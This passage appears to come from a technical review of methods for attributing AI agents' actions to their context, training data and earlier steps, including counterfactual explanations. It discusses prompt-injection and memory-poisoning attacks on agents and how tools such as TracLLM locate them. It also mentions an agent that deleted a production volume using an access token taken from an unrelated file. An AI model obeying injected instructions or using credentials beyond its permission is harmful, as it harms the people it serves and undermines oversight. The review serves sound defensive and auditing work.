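A score for a single run can also depend on other runs. Beechey and Şimşek, for example, fill in missing features from the states s′ that the agent visits. If it knows only the features C, the probability of the action is

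π̃(C) = Σ p(s′ | C) × π(a | s′)

The weight p(s′ | C) is how often the agent is in state s′ when it observes those features, so the score depends on which states the agent usually visits.

Suppose the analyst scores the injected note by keeping the new account and replacing the customer's message with one from a randomly chosen run. Only 1% of the messages contain a note, so the probability of a refund falls to 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059, and the note scores 0.95 − 0.059 = 0.891. Now suppose the attack spreads until half of all messages contain a note. Replacing the message then gives a refund probability of 0.50, and the note's score falls to 0.45. The score roughly halves because other people sent similar notes, even though the agent, its input and its action in the run under review are the same in both cases.

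Deleting the note gives 0.90 both times. Anyone who instead publishes a score based on other cases should say which population they came from.

### Trained explainers

Beechey and Şimşek train networks to estimate Shapley values. Training reduces the networks' average error over the states the agent visits, so a state that makes up 1% of visits has about 1% of the weight.

Suppose such a network has learned only the usual pattern in the 1,000 runs, so it always gives 0.20 to account age and 0 to the note. In the runs with a note, the scores have to add up to 0.90. The final correction splits the missing 0.70 equally, giving 0.55 to account age and 0.35 to the note. The correct scores are 0 and 0.90, so the network ranks account age above the note in every run where the note mattered. Yet its mean squared error over all 1,000 runs is only about 0.003, and Beechey and Şimşek treat anything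 below 0.01 as low.

A flexible enough explainer network, trained perfectly, would provably give exact scores for every state the agent ever visits, however rare. The problem is therefore approximation error, but a low average error on common states is not a good reason to trust a trained explainer on an unusual one.

### A regression in place of the agent

Chaduvula and colleagues tested attribution first on ordinary classifiers and then on records of agents at work. The classifiers, a logistic regression on word frequencies and a small neural network, read online job postings and decided whether each job was in IT. The team altered the input slightly and checked whether the most important words stayed in the same order, using a rank correlation where 1 means an identical order. The regression scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61. These scores measure only stability, so a method that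 made the same mistake every time would score 1. On average, "software" pushed the regression towards IT, "accounting" pushed it away, and "development" had almost no effect.

For agents, the team used two benchmarks. TAU-bench Airline has 50 customer service tasks, such as rebooking a flight, and an agent running OpenAI's o4-mini completed 28 of them. AssistantBench has 33 tasks that involve searching the web, and a browser agent running GPT-4.1 completed 2. (The paper gives its accuracy as 17.39%, although 2 out of 33 is 6%.)

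Another model, GPT-5, then marked each run as satisfying or violating each of six rubrics. Its input included the record of the run but not whether the agent had succeeded. The team then fitted a logistic regression that predicted success on the airline tasks from the six labels, and applied SHAP to the regression.

| Rubric (TAU-bench Airline) | Fault in failed runs | Fault in successful runs | Mean absolute SHAP score |
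|---|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | 63% | 42% | 0.473 |
| State tracking | 53% | 19% | 0.422 |
| Tool correctness | 32% | 45% | 0.415 |
| Tool choice | 26% | 29% | 0.122 |
| Error awareness and recovery | 68% | 68% | 0.115 |
| Plan adherence | 21% | 13% | 0.090 |

A state-tracking fault means the agent lost track of the facts and, for instance, acted on an out-of-date booking. An intent-alignment fault means its actions did not fit the goal of the task.

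The mean absolute score leaves out the direction of an effect. Tool correctness ranks third, almost level with state tracking, yet tool errors were more common in successful runs. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these errors were minor and recoverable, and that the agents that made them may have been trying more complex uses of their tools.

SHAP does give a separate score for every run here, and the paper plots them with one point per run. But the scores explain the regression's prediction of success. They do not explain any action the agent took, and the six labels were not among the agent's inputs, since GPT-5 wrote them afterwards. For a linear model like this one, the usual SHAP score for rubric r in one run is

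score = w × (x − x̄)

where w is the regression's weight for the rubric, x is 1 if the run had the fault and 0 if it did not, and x̄ is the average of x over the reference runs. Only x changes from run to run. If the reference is all 50 runs, the published average of 0.422 implies a score of about −0.66 for every run with a state-tracking fault and +0.31 for every run without one, measured in log-odds of success. A run that the fault ruined and a run that it left unharmed get exactly the same score.

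Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the scores show what drives the regression's predictions, not what caused a specific run to fail. They conclude that attribution can summarise many runs but cannot reliably diagnose failures in one. Their experiment supports this only for attribution applied to a second model, because it did not test attribution over the agent's own input at a single step. They accept that scores for a single step can be informative if they come with the actions available to the agent, the state it was in and a way to combine the steps.

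### Rubric findings as averages

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend the rubric labels as the better tool for diagnosing a single run. Each label describes one run and can direct an investigator to the step where the agent lost track of a booking. But the main findings drawn from the labels are averages too.

The published rates are consistent with a state-tracking fault in 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones. The paper's table of runs, however, lists 22 failures and 28 successes, so at least three runs changed category somewhere in the analysis. If the counts of 19 and 31 are right, nine failed runs had no state-tracking fault, and explaining every failure by this fault would be wrong for nearly half of them.

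The samples are also small. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for the difference in state-tracking faults, which is weak evidence after comparing six rubrics on each of two benchmarks. On AssistantBench, the paper highlights poor tool choice as decisive because it appeared in 15 of 31 failed runs and in neither of the two successful ones. But if tool choice were unrelated to success, two runs picked at random from the 33 would both be free of the fault 29% of the time.

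According to the abstract, state-tracking faults reduce the probability of success by 49%. The figure comes from comparing runs with the fault, 37.5% of which succeeded, with runs without it, 73.5% of which succeeded. Difficult tasks could cause both the faults and the failures, in which case preventing the faults would help less than the figure suggests. The paper's limitations section uses more careful wording. It calls such conclusions primarily correlational and notes that GPT-5's labels introduce some subjectivity.

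Even a correct label shows only that something went wrong in a run. Six runs with a state-tracking fault succeeded anyway, so finding the fault in a failed run doesn't establish that it caused the failure. An investigator would have to correct the agent's mistaken belief at that step and see whether the rest of the run turned out differently.

### The case for explaining behaviours

People sometimes need an aggregate explanation. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue in *BXRL* for explaining the recurring patterns that lead to failures instead of the failures themselves. They give the example of a music recommender that works well, except that it answers 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown" by Europe. Nothing is wrong with the song, so no single recommendation needs explaining, but the pattern is a serious bug that the operator can see only by looking at many requests together.

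In their other example, which is real, three warehouse robots collided and started a large fire. People had seen the robots "play chicken", driving at each other at speed and swerving at the last moment. An explanation of that one collision might overfit, covering details specific to the episode but missing the habit.

Rachum and colleagues define a behaviour measure as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For a self-driving car that follows others too closely, they suggest

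m(π) = average of 1 − π(slow down | o)

over a fixed set of observations o in which another car is close ahead. For the refund agent, m could be the average probability of a refund over conversations in which no customer asked for one. The question "why does the agent behave like this?" then becomes "why is m high?". With a fixed set of observations, m can be computed without running the agent in its environment. It can also be differentiated with respect to the weights of the policy's network, which several existing explanation methods require.

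The argument is convincing when an agent makes the same mistake often and each instance does little harm, but it is less convincing for consequential actions. Rachum and colleagues require, among other things, that a behaviour recur in several episodes, and an agent may delete a production database only once. Their measure also excludes consequences by design, so it gives the same value whether the refund was for five dollars or five thousand.

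Overfitting is a fault when the aim is to predict new cases, so a company that wants to prevent the next bad refund should worry about it. A customer, an insurer or a court asking about one refund wants to explain that refund, and a detail peculiar to that run, such as an injected note, may be the whole explanation. A measure averaged over all 1,000 runs would mostly reflect account age, and a company that changed the agent on that basis could leave it just as vulnerable to injected notes.

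The definition is broad enough to cover one situation. One example in *BXRL* is the difference between the probabilities of two actions given a single observation, which is close to asking why the agent issued a refund instead of replying about the parcel. The disagreement is mostly about how many situations to include, which is hard to decide even for a simple behaviour. Rachum and colleagues point out that one driver overtakes from 20 metres behind and another from 10, so a measure based on one distance can miss the other driver. They provide a driving simulator and a sample measure of collision-prone behaviour, built from six hand-picked situations. They also describe how three existing methods could be adapted to explain such measures, but they have not yet implemented an explanation method.

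### Attribution to training data

One of those three methods scores an agent's training data instead of its current input. Researchers first used it to explain single decisions and have since moved towards explaining overall performance.

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories. The method groups similar trajectories into clusters, then trains a new agent for each cluster on all the data except that cluster. It attributes a decision to the cluster whose removal most changes the agent's action in the same state. If several clusters tie, it picks the one whose removal changes the data least.

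The method was tested on a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid lava, using 60 trajectories in 10 clusters. When the agent moved right from one cell, some of the trajectories the method credited came from distant parts of the grid, and a search for similar past situations would have missed them. Removing any one cluster changed the agent's choice in at most 14% of states. If two clusters teach the agent the same behaviour, removing only one may change nothing, as with leave-one-out on inputs.

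In one study, 10 people who knew the grid well picked the credited trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. This shows that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study, confirmed parts of the technical claims but could not support the claim about people because the original study was so limited. They had only part of the original code. In their version of the grid, the most frequently credited cluster accounted for 50% of decisions, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over five random seeds, so the credit depended a good deal on chance in training.

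Retraining for every cluster is impractical for a large model. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid it for agents that learn while they act, in alternating rounds of collecting experience and updating the policy. For each record of experience z in a round, they compare two gradients:

influence of z = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z)

θ is the network's weights, L is the training objective for that record, f is the quantity to be explained, and the sum is over the updates that used the record. A positive score means that training on the record increased f.

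The function f has two versions. The first is log π(a | s), the log-probability of one action in one state. In a driving simulator, the action was slowing down and the state was being close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those where slowing down had gone better than expected or another action had gone worse, whatever the traffic. Later, the influential records came from similar traffic situations. Towards the end, the influence scores were mostly noise.

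The second version of f estimates overall return, and the practical gains come from targets of this kind. By discarding records that scored badly, Hu and colleagues needed 20% to 67% fewer training rounds to match standard training on a set of games and simulated robots. They also trained a language model to be less toxic in about a quarter of the usual time. But they acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. The scores cover only one training round, but a record also affects what the agent does next, and so what it learns from later.

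*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation over later rounds, with overall return as the only target. It found records in a simulated moon landing that looked harmful within one round but helped in the long run. It also compared its scores with the effect of removing groups of records and retraining over two rounds. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 for two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores how an effect carries through later updates. These correlations are low, but filtering the data with the scores still reduced the experience needed by an average of 43% over six tasks. A filter discards many records at once, so it can work well even if it is wrong about a lot of them, but someone who wants to know which record led to one action needs the scores to be right about that record.

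In principle, one could apply Hu and colleagues' first target to PocketOS by treating the volumeDelete command as the action and everything in the agent's context as the state. Only Anthropic has the training records this requires, and the scores would cover one round of a long training process. Rachum and colleagues suggest replacing that target with a measure of behaviour across many situations. Such a measure would be better suited to explaining the model's known habit of taking access tokens than to explaining the deletion.

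## Which earlier steps in the run led to the action?

When an agent takes a consequential action, its context may hold dozens of earlier steps, many of which it wrote itself. Analysts can score these steps much as they score the parts of a single prompt, but the order of the steps affects the scores, and so does the fact that later steps often repeat or build on earlier ones.

Analysts first divide the trajectory into components. Qian and colleagues treat a tool call and its result as separate components, while *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* joins them because they form a single exchange. If an analyst deletes a call but keeps its result, the agent sees output from a call that is missing from the trajectory. The size of a component also matters, because a long policy document may contain one sentence that encourages the action and another that discourages it, and a single score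 for the document combines the two effects.

Most of the methods then require the analyst to measure the probability that the model gives to the recorded action after some change to its context. One pass through the model with the recorded text in place gives the probability of every token in that text, so the model does not have to generate the action again. The analyst needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

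### Removing components

The refund agent's leave-one-out scores (0.37 for the memory, 0.30 for the user's request and −0.40 for the policy note) are differences in probability. The probability of a long command is usually a tiny number, so researchers who work with language models tend to compare logarithms instead:

score of i = log π(a | h) − log π(a | h without i)

With natural logarithms, the scores are 2.59 for the memory, 1.39 for the request and −0.69 for the note. The note changed the probability most but has the score closest to zero, because these scores measure ratios. Removing the note doubles the probability of a refund, while removing the memory divides it by 13.

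The model may also have acted on what it learned in training, with little influence from the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) offers a rule for distinguishing this case from one where the context mattered. It sets negative scores to zero, converts the rest to shares of the total, and credits the context only for components with at least an average share. The memory's share is 65% and the request's is 35%, so the rule credits both. But shares don't show how large an effect is. If the scores were a hundred times smaller, the shares would be the same, even though removing either component would hardly change anything.

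Leave-one-out handles redundancy badly, and redundancy is common in trajectories because agents write down what they have just learned. Suppose the refund agent reads the memory entry and writes, "Past refunds earned high ratings, so I will issue one," and that with this sentence in its context it issues a refund 95% of the time, whether or not the memory entry is still there. Leave-one-out then gives the memory a score of zero and attributes the refund to the agent's own sentence. That is correct for the record as written, but the agent might never have written the sentence without the memory. To find out, an analyst would have to delete the entry and rerun the agent from that point, not just rescore the record.

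In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) showed that leave-one-out can perform badly when text is repeated. They inserted the same malicious instruction at five random places in long documents, asked Llama 3.1-8B a question about each document, and tested whether various methods could find the passages that caused its wrong answers. Of the five passages that leave-one-out ranked highest, only 17% to 21% contained the instruction on average, depending on the dataset.

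Removing several components at once avoids much of this problem. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME, the local surrogate method, to a language model's context. It repeatedly deletes a random selection of sentences, giving each sentence an even chance of deletion, and fits the linear model to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the original response. Because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, the fit includes a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients serve as scores. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

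Applied to all eight rows of the refund table without the penalty, this method gives scores of 3.21 for the memory, 1.52 for the request and −1.09 for the note. The change of scale improves the fit. For the request and memory together, the model predicts a refund probability of 0.69, closer to the true 0.80 than the plain linear fit's 0.59. But like a Shapley value, each score depends mostly on contexts that never occurred.

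Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the method on contexts containing a prompt injection, and it ranked the injection first more than 95% of the time. In the harder test with five copies, 72% to 90% of the passages it picked were malicious.

TracLLM did better in that test, at 94% to 98%. It splits the context into groups of passages, scores each group as a unit, keeps the five best groups, splits each of those in half, and repeats until each group contains a single passage. The number of model calls therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of passages. For one set of long stories, TracLLM took about 11 minutes per answer, while Shapley sampling of similar accuracy took more than 70.

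A much faster method did almost as well. It shows the model each passage on its own and measures the probability of the answer, which took about five seconds. But it does poorly when the answer depends on two passages together. In one test, one passage gave Bob's favourite phrase and another contained an instruction to answer with that phrase. The faster method found 14% of such passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

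Wang and colleagues also tried TracLLM on an agent that works with medical records. The agent's context held 50 memory entries, three of them malicious. Across five kinds of attack, TracLLM put at least 98% of the malicious entries in its top five. The attacks had succeeded between 74% and 93% of the time, and removing those five entries cut the success rate to 7% or less.

TracLLM is good at finding components that may have led to the action, but its scores are less informative about the actual run. When it uses Shapley values, it adds the components in different orders and averages only the largest fifth of each component's gains. The refund agent has six orders, so TracLLM would keep one gain for each component: 0.75 for the memory, 0.50 for the request and −0.01 for the policy note. Both large gains come from orders in which the component is added before the note, and the note's own effect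 almost disappears from the scores.

Some analysts will still want plain leave-one-out scores for a very long context. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate all of them without testing every deletion. The method treats deletion as a gradual reduction in the model's attention to a token, and expands the measured probability as a Taylor series in the sizes of these reductions. Backpropagation gives the first-order term for every token at once, and random directions give estimates of the higher-order terms. The method then measures the scores of the few most uncertain tokens directly.

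If the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, reaching an error of about ε takes a number of model evaluations proportional to √(log(1/ε))/ε, however long the context is. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. In their experiments on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, the terms shrank in roughly the way the proof requires. The method needs the model's gradients, and it gives redundant components low scores, as exact leave-one-out does.

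### Revealing the run in order

Qian and colleagues start with an empty record and add the components in the order in which they occurred. After each addition they measure the log-probability of the target action, and the component's score is the gain:

gain of component i = log π(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log π(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

For the refund agent, the gains depend on whether the system loads the memory before or after the user's request:

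| Order of arrival | Note | Memory | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, memory, request | −0.69 | 2.30 | 1.39 |
| Note, request, memory | −0.69 | 2.59 | 1.10 |

Each row adds up to 3.00, the logarithm of 0.40/0.02. The memory and the request reinforce each other, and whichever arrives second gets the credit for the extra effect they have together. The memory gets more credit in either order here, but if the interaction were stronger, the ranking could depend on how the software assembles the prompt. Shapley values avoid this by averaging over all orders, but a trajectory has only one real order, and there is a good case for using it.

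The gains also treat repetition differently from leave-one-out scores. In the example where the agent writes a sentence about high ratings, the memory, which arrives after the request, keeps its gain of 2.59, and the sentence gets a gain of only 0.86 for the further rise from 0.40 to 0.95. Leave-one-out gives the memory no credit. When two components carry the same information, the prefix method credits the earlier one, which is often what an investigator wants. But it scores an early component as if the rest of the run had not happened, so it cannot show whether the component still mattered by the time the agent acted. The gain equals the leave-one-out score only for the last component.

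Once the gains have identified an important component, Qian and colleagues score the sentences inside it. They use the context up to and including that component, written C here, and add two quantities for each sentence s:

drop(s) = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C without s)

hold(s) = log π(a | s alone) − log π(a | C)

A high drop means the action needed the sentence, and a high hold means the sentence comes close to producing the action on its own. Adding the two cancels log π(a | C) and leaves log π(a | s alone) − log π(a | C without s), which doesn't include the probability of the action in the context the agent had.

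This can give a low score to a sentence that matters only in combination with others. If the refund agent's three inputs were sentences in one component, the memory would score 2.30 and the request −0.69, even though deleting the request cuts the probability of a refund from 0.40 to 0.10. Reporting the drop and the hold separately would therefore be better.

Qian and colleagues tried the method on eight trajectories that they generated with Llama-3.1-70B, and they used the same model to compute the scores. They wrote seven of the cases themselves and took the other from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions. (The refund case, which they use to introduce the problem, is not among the eight.)

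In one case, a family finance assistant is told to be extremely frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive gaming laptop, and later reports that the laptop helped them earn $800. When the user asks about a $1,000 ergonomic chair, the assistant recommends it. The report about the laptop had the largest gain of any component, and within it the sentence about the $800 scored highest. This explanation is believable, and the model's probabilities moved in the direction it predicts. But the team did not rerun the assistant without the laptop story, so nobody knows whether it would have advised against the chair.

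In another case, attribution contradicted the agent's own account. The agent, a research assistant, failed to find a report that the user had described, said it had found alternative sources, and wrote a training manual. The user's prompt scored highest in the attribution, above the search results.

In a third case, a fitness coach agent avoided heavy exercises for a user who had earlier reported a knee injury. The agent's reply to that report scored highest, above the report itself. This difficulty is common in trajectories because the step that most directly supports an action is often the agent's own summary of something else.

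For a numerical comparison, five annotators marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the team kept only those all five had marked. The drop-and-hold score ranked one of these sentences first 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages correspond to 15 and 13 out of 16, so the lead may amount to only two components. The comparison covers only sentences within components the method had already selected, so it does not test whether the gains pick the right components.

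### Results on longer runs

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, from Huawei, does test this on 1,351 trajectories from existing agent safety benchmarks, the longest of which has 97 components. Each trajectory has a target action and one earlier component labelled as the action's primary cause, sometimes with a chain of further steps. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled component first.

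| Target action | Runs scored | Prefix gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the user's task | 409 | 62% | 37% |
| Unsafe action | 531 | 34% | 54% |
| Refusal | 409 | 15% | 70% |
| All | 1,349 | 37% | 54% |

Neither method is reliable, and which one does better depends on the kind of action. A likely reason is that the prefix method favours whichever component first sets the topic, because that component makes any text on the topic more probable. When an agent is simply doing what the user asked, that component is usually the request, which is also the labelled answer, but the two usually differ when the agent refuses something later in the run. For refusals, the prefix method ranked the labelled component first in only 15% of runs. Its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the labelled component) was 0.505, so the labelled component must have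 come second in at least two fifths of runs.

Leave-one-out, by contrast, does worse when other steps separate the cause from the action. It ranked the labelled cause of an unsafe action first 85% of the time when that cause came immediately before the action, but only 37% of the time when other steps came between them. For ordinary tasks the figures were 100% and 12%. The 100% is weak evidence because those runs had only two candidates, the system instructions and the user's request. The 12% may be low because later steps repeat the content of the request, so deleting the request itself makes little difference.

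Leave-one-out was also better at finding the steps that carried out an unsafe action (64% to 90% were in its top three) than the steps that spread an attack (21% to 29%).

### Following the chain back

One solution is to explain the intermediate steps as well. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer that travel insurance will cover a full refund. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the previous turn, which confirms the cancellation through a tool but doesn't mention insurance. The claim came from an earlier assessment, in which the agent combined the customer's health reason with an insurance field in a booking record. The agent had found the booking using a user ID the customer gave near the start.

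Tokengeist starts from the claim, selects up to three of the highest-scoring earlier turns, and then treats each as a new target. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that requested that result. It stops at turns written by the user or the system's operator. On conversations from two customer service and tool-use benchmarks, this recursive method found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for ordinary attribution.

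Part of this gain comes from how original sources are defined, because only user and system turns count and the recursion is designed to continue until it reaches one. Tang and colleagues also compared individual links with the labelled ones, using a score that penalises extra links. Recursion still gained 23 to 44 points with the two strongest scoring methods. Language models produced the labelled chains, and people decided only the few cases where the models disagreed most.

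*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) estimates the links more experimentally. It removes each unit of the input and of the model's reasoning in turn, measures how the log-probabilities of later units change, and fits a linear model with a coefficient for each link.

An early step in a run may not have affected the final action, even if a chain of causes connects them. For example, a customer's use of French may cause the agent to summarise the complaint in French, and that summary may lead to a refund, but the same complaint in English would have led to the same refund.

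### Different questions about the same action

An agent's action usually involves several decisions. A refund command specifies a tool, an order and an amount, and each may have a different origin. At PocketOS, the credential error may have prompted the deletion, but the token used for it came from an unrelated file.

A single score for the whole command can obscure which step did more to bring about the refund. Suppose the refund agent's command includes a six-digit order number that appears only in the user's request. The log-probability of the command is the log-probability of choosing a refund plus that of writing this order number. Deleting the request lowers the first term by 1.39 and, if the model then has to guess the number, lowers the second by about 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The request now scores about 15.2 and the memory still scores 2.59, although the memory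 had more influence on the choice of a refund.

*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) makes the auditor's question part of the input to attribution. In its main example, an airline agent cancels a reservation. If the auditor asks which policy governed the action, the answer is a rule in the agent's instructions, followed by the steps in which the agent applied it and the customer confirmed. If the auditor asks where the reservation ID came from, the answer is the customer's request.

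Their method does not need access to the model that acted. It gives the recorded run to a small open model as a stand-in, with a choice between the action that the agent took and an alternative that leaves out whatever the auditor is asking about. For a question about an ID, the alternative is to act without committing to that ID. For a question about policy, it is to wait and continue meeting the policy's conditions. The method measures how strongly the stand-in prefers the real action, J, and averages this over both ways of labelling the two options. It then scores each token i in the history:

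score of token i = ‖∇J‖₁ × exp(R / τ)

The first factor is the token's gradient saliency, computed from J instead of the action's probability. R is the similarity between the token and the words of the question, and τ controls how much that similarity counts. To score a whole step, the method adds up its token scores and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long steps don't score higher just because they are long. The method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 passes for leave-one-out on the same runs.

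The full system uses three stand-in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. If all three rank the same step first, the system accepts it as the source. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses among their top three candidates.

To test it, Liu and colleagues built A3Bench, a set of 1,396 questions about recorded agent actions, each with one labelled source. A typical run has 23 steps before the action. On 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, the system found the source 64.5% of the time. The best commercial model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4% when it read the whole run and answered directly. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, and the totals hide large differences between types of question:

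| Question | Stand-in system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy rule governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did this value come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The system is weakest at tracing where a value came from. In one run, a customer asked an agent to find their new address in their order history. The ZIP code first appeared in a tool result at step 12, and the agent used it at step 17 to update an order and at step 18 to update the customer's account. Asked for the source of the value in step 18, the system chose step 17 and Claude correctly chose step 12. Nearly three quarters of the system's errors on such questions were of this kind. Neither the gradient nor the similarity score accounts for which mention came first. For an exact value like a ZIP code,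 a text search for its first appearance would often do better.

The questions change the rankings. In a test on 40 runs, the team varied the question while keeping the run and the action fixed. The mean reciprocal rank of the correct source was 0.671 with the original question, 0.510 with a vague one, and 0.355 with a question that had a different answer. When the rankings for that last question were scored against its own answer, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.695.

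Liu and colleagues also ran older methods on the same stand-in models. The prefix method was poor at identifying a single source, ranking the labelled step first for 26% of questions with one stand-in, 7% with another and 0.1% with the third. Even with the third, though, the labelled step was in the top three for 42% of questions. The refusals in the Huawei benchmark were similar, in that something else regularly ranked first. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled step first for 32% to 45% of questions, and with one stand-in it beat the new method's 38%. The older methods were at a disadvantage because they did not receive the question, and they scored the probabilities of models that had not taken the action. These results are a good reason not to rely on the prefix method's top answer when using a stand-in, but a weaker reason to reject the method when the agent's own model is available.

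### What the labels mean

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with labels. Wang and colleagues had unusually good labels, because they had inserted the malicious text themselves and could show that the attacks mostly failed without the passages TracLLM found. An investigator of a real incident seldom has labels as good.

The labels in the agent benchmarks are judgments by people or language models that read the run. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* used a language model to help write its labels and acknowledges that some runs have other plausible explanations. For A3Bench, GPT-5.6, which was not among the models tested, drafted the labels and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 questions that both examined. Across the whole benchmark, reviewers flagged 17.6% of the labels because another source was also plausible, and settled on one by discussion.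 Without the flagged questions, the stand-in system still leads Claude by 70.4% to 67.9%. If the four types of question count equally, Claude leads by 66.4% to 65.0%.

A reader can see which text would justify an action but not which text caused it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model's statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the sentence caused the claim but does not support it. They evaluated their own method on contributive attribution by removing the sentences it scored highest and measuring how far the probability of the response fell, which requires no annotators.

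Liu and colleagues state that their traces describe the visible basis for an action and do not establish what happened inside the model that acted. One of their experiments, which compared attribution by the acting model, the open model Qwen3.5-9B, with attribution by stand-in models, supports this. Some stand-ins agreed better with the labels even though they were much worse at reproducing the agent's actions. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that a stand-in doesn't need to behave like the agent. It also suggests that the labels are mostly about the text, since a method that detected what caused Qwen's actions should work better with access to Qwen.

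If a company asks where an account number came from, the record can usually show which step introduced it. It is harder to tell whether a policy led to an action. In one A3Bench run, a shop's agent asks a customer to confirm a new address before changing it, and the labelled source is a rule that requires confirmation before any update. The rule justifies what the agent did, but GPT-4.1 may have learned in training to ask before changing customer records, in which case it would have asked without the rule.

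## What change in the situation would have led to a different action?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the situation that would have made the agent act differently. For example, if a bank's software refuses a loan, the explanation might be that the software would have approved it if the applicant had earned £5,000 more. Unlike leave-one-out scoring, a counterfactual search starts from the alternative action and looks for the smallest change that leads to it. That change can add or reword information as well as remove it.

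### The smallest change that works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell introduced the usual form of this search for classifiers in 2018. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as minimising the sum of two terms:

L(x′) = λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real situation, x′ is an altered one, f(x′) is the model's output in the altered situation, and y′ is the output the analyst wants. The first term penalises differences between f(x′) and y′. The second, d, penalises distance between x and x′, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

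For the refund agent, let f be the probability of a refund, let y′ be 0, and let d be the number of inputs removed. With λ = 10, the main candidates are:

| Change | Inputs removed | Probability of a refund | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Remove the memory | 1 | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Remove the user's message | 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Remove the policy note | 1 | 0.80 | 7.40 |
| Remove the message and the memory | 2 | 0.01 | 2.00 |

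Removing the memory entry has the lowest total, so the explanation is that the agent would almost certainly not have issued a refund without it. The answer is the same for any λ between about 6.3 and 1,250. With a smaller λ, changing nothing has the lowest total, and with a larger λ, the search removes the message as well as the memory entry.

Even with no change, the agent was more likely than not to do something else, so it is better to count only changes that bring the refund probability down to a set threshold, such as at most 5%. Removing the memory is the only single removal that meets this threshold. If the threshold is 10%, removing the message also meets it, so there are two equally small explanations.

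Gajcin and Dusparic call this abundance of acceptable counterfactuals the Rashomon effect. Letting the search add text makes the problem worse, because many short additions to the policy note would probably also prevent the refund. The explanation then depends on the choice of distance. If d counts tokens, deleting a short message is a smaller change than deleting a long memory entry, even if the memory had more influence.

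People don't always prefer the closest counterfactual. In a pilot study in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 20 crowd workers preferred the closest one in only 63.81% of cases. A model developed from a second study, with 41 people and realistic credit applications, predicted their choices with 84.37% accuracy. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) uses several criteria to choose counterfactuals for smart homes that run on explicit rules, including how many things must change, how recently the required state last occurred and how unusual it is. One of its explanations is that a lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. In a study with 17 people, preferences depended on the context. An investigator who publishes one counterfactual should say how the search measured distance and which other changes were nearly as close.

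### Goals, plans and luck

Because agents act in sequence, two situations that look alike may be many steps apart. Two squares on either side of a wall differ by one coordinate, but an agent may need a long detour to get from one to the other. Some changes are also impossible under the rules of the environment, such as moving the goal in a game. Classifiers have a milder version of this problem. For example, a search for changes that would get a loan approved might return an applicant who has gained a master's degree but is still the same age.

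The action may also depend on something outside the current state. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a self-driving taxi that takes a long route because it is on its way to pick up another passenger. Testing small changes to the traffic or the taxi's position would not reveal the explanation, which is that the taxi would have taken the short route if its goal had been to deliver the current passenger.

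Their survey sorts counterfactuals by what changes in the situation and what changes in the agent's behaviour. It takes five possible causes from earlier work by Dazeley and colleagues, and each can change a single action, a plan or a whole policy, which makes 15 kinds of counterfactual. The examples here apply the five causes to a single action by the refund agent:

| What changes | Possible explanation |
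|---|---|
| Features of the state | With no memory of past refunds, the agent would have looked up the parcel. |
| Goal | If its goal had been to answer the question, it would have looked up the parcel. |
| Preference between objectives | If it had put cost above ratings, it would have offered an apology. |
| Outside event | If the parcel had arrived during the conversation, it would have confirmed delivery. |
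| Expectations, such as laws and social rules | If company rules had required approval, it would have asked a manager. |

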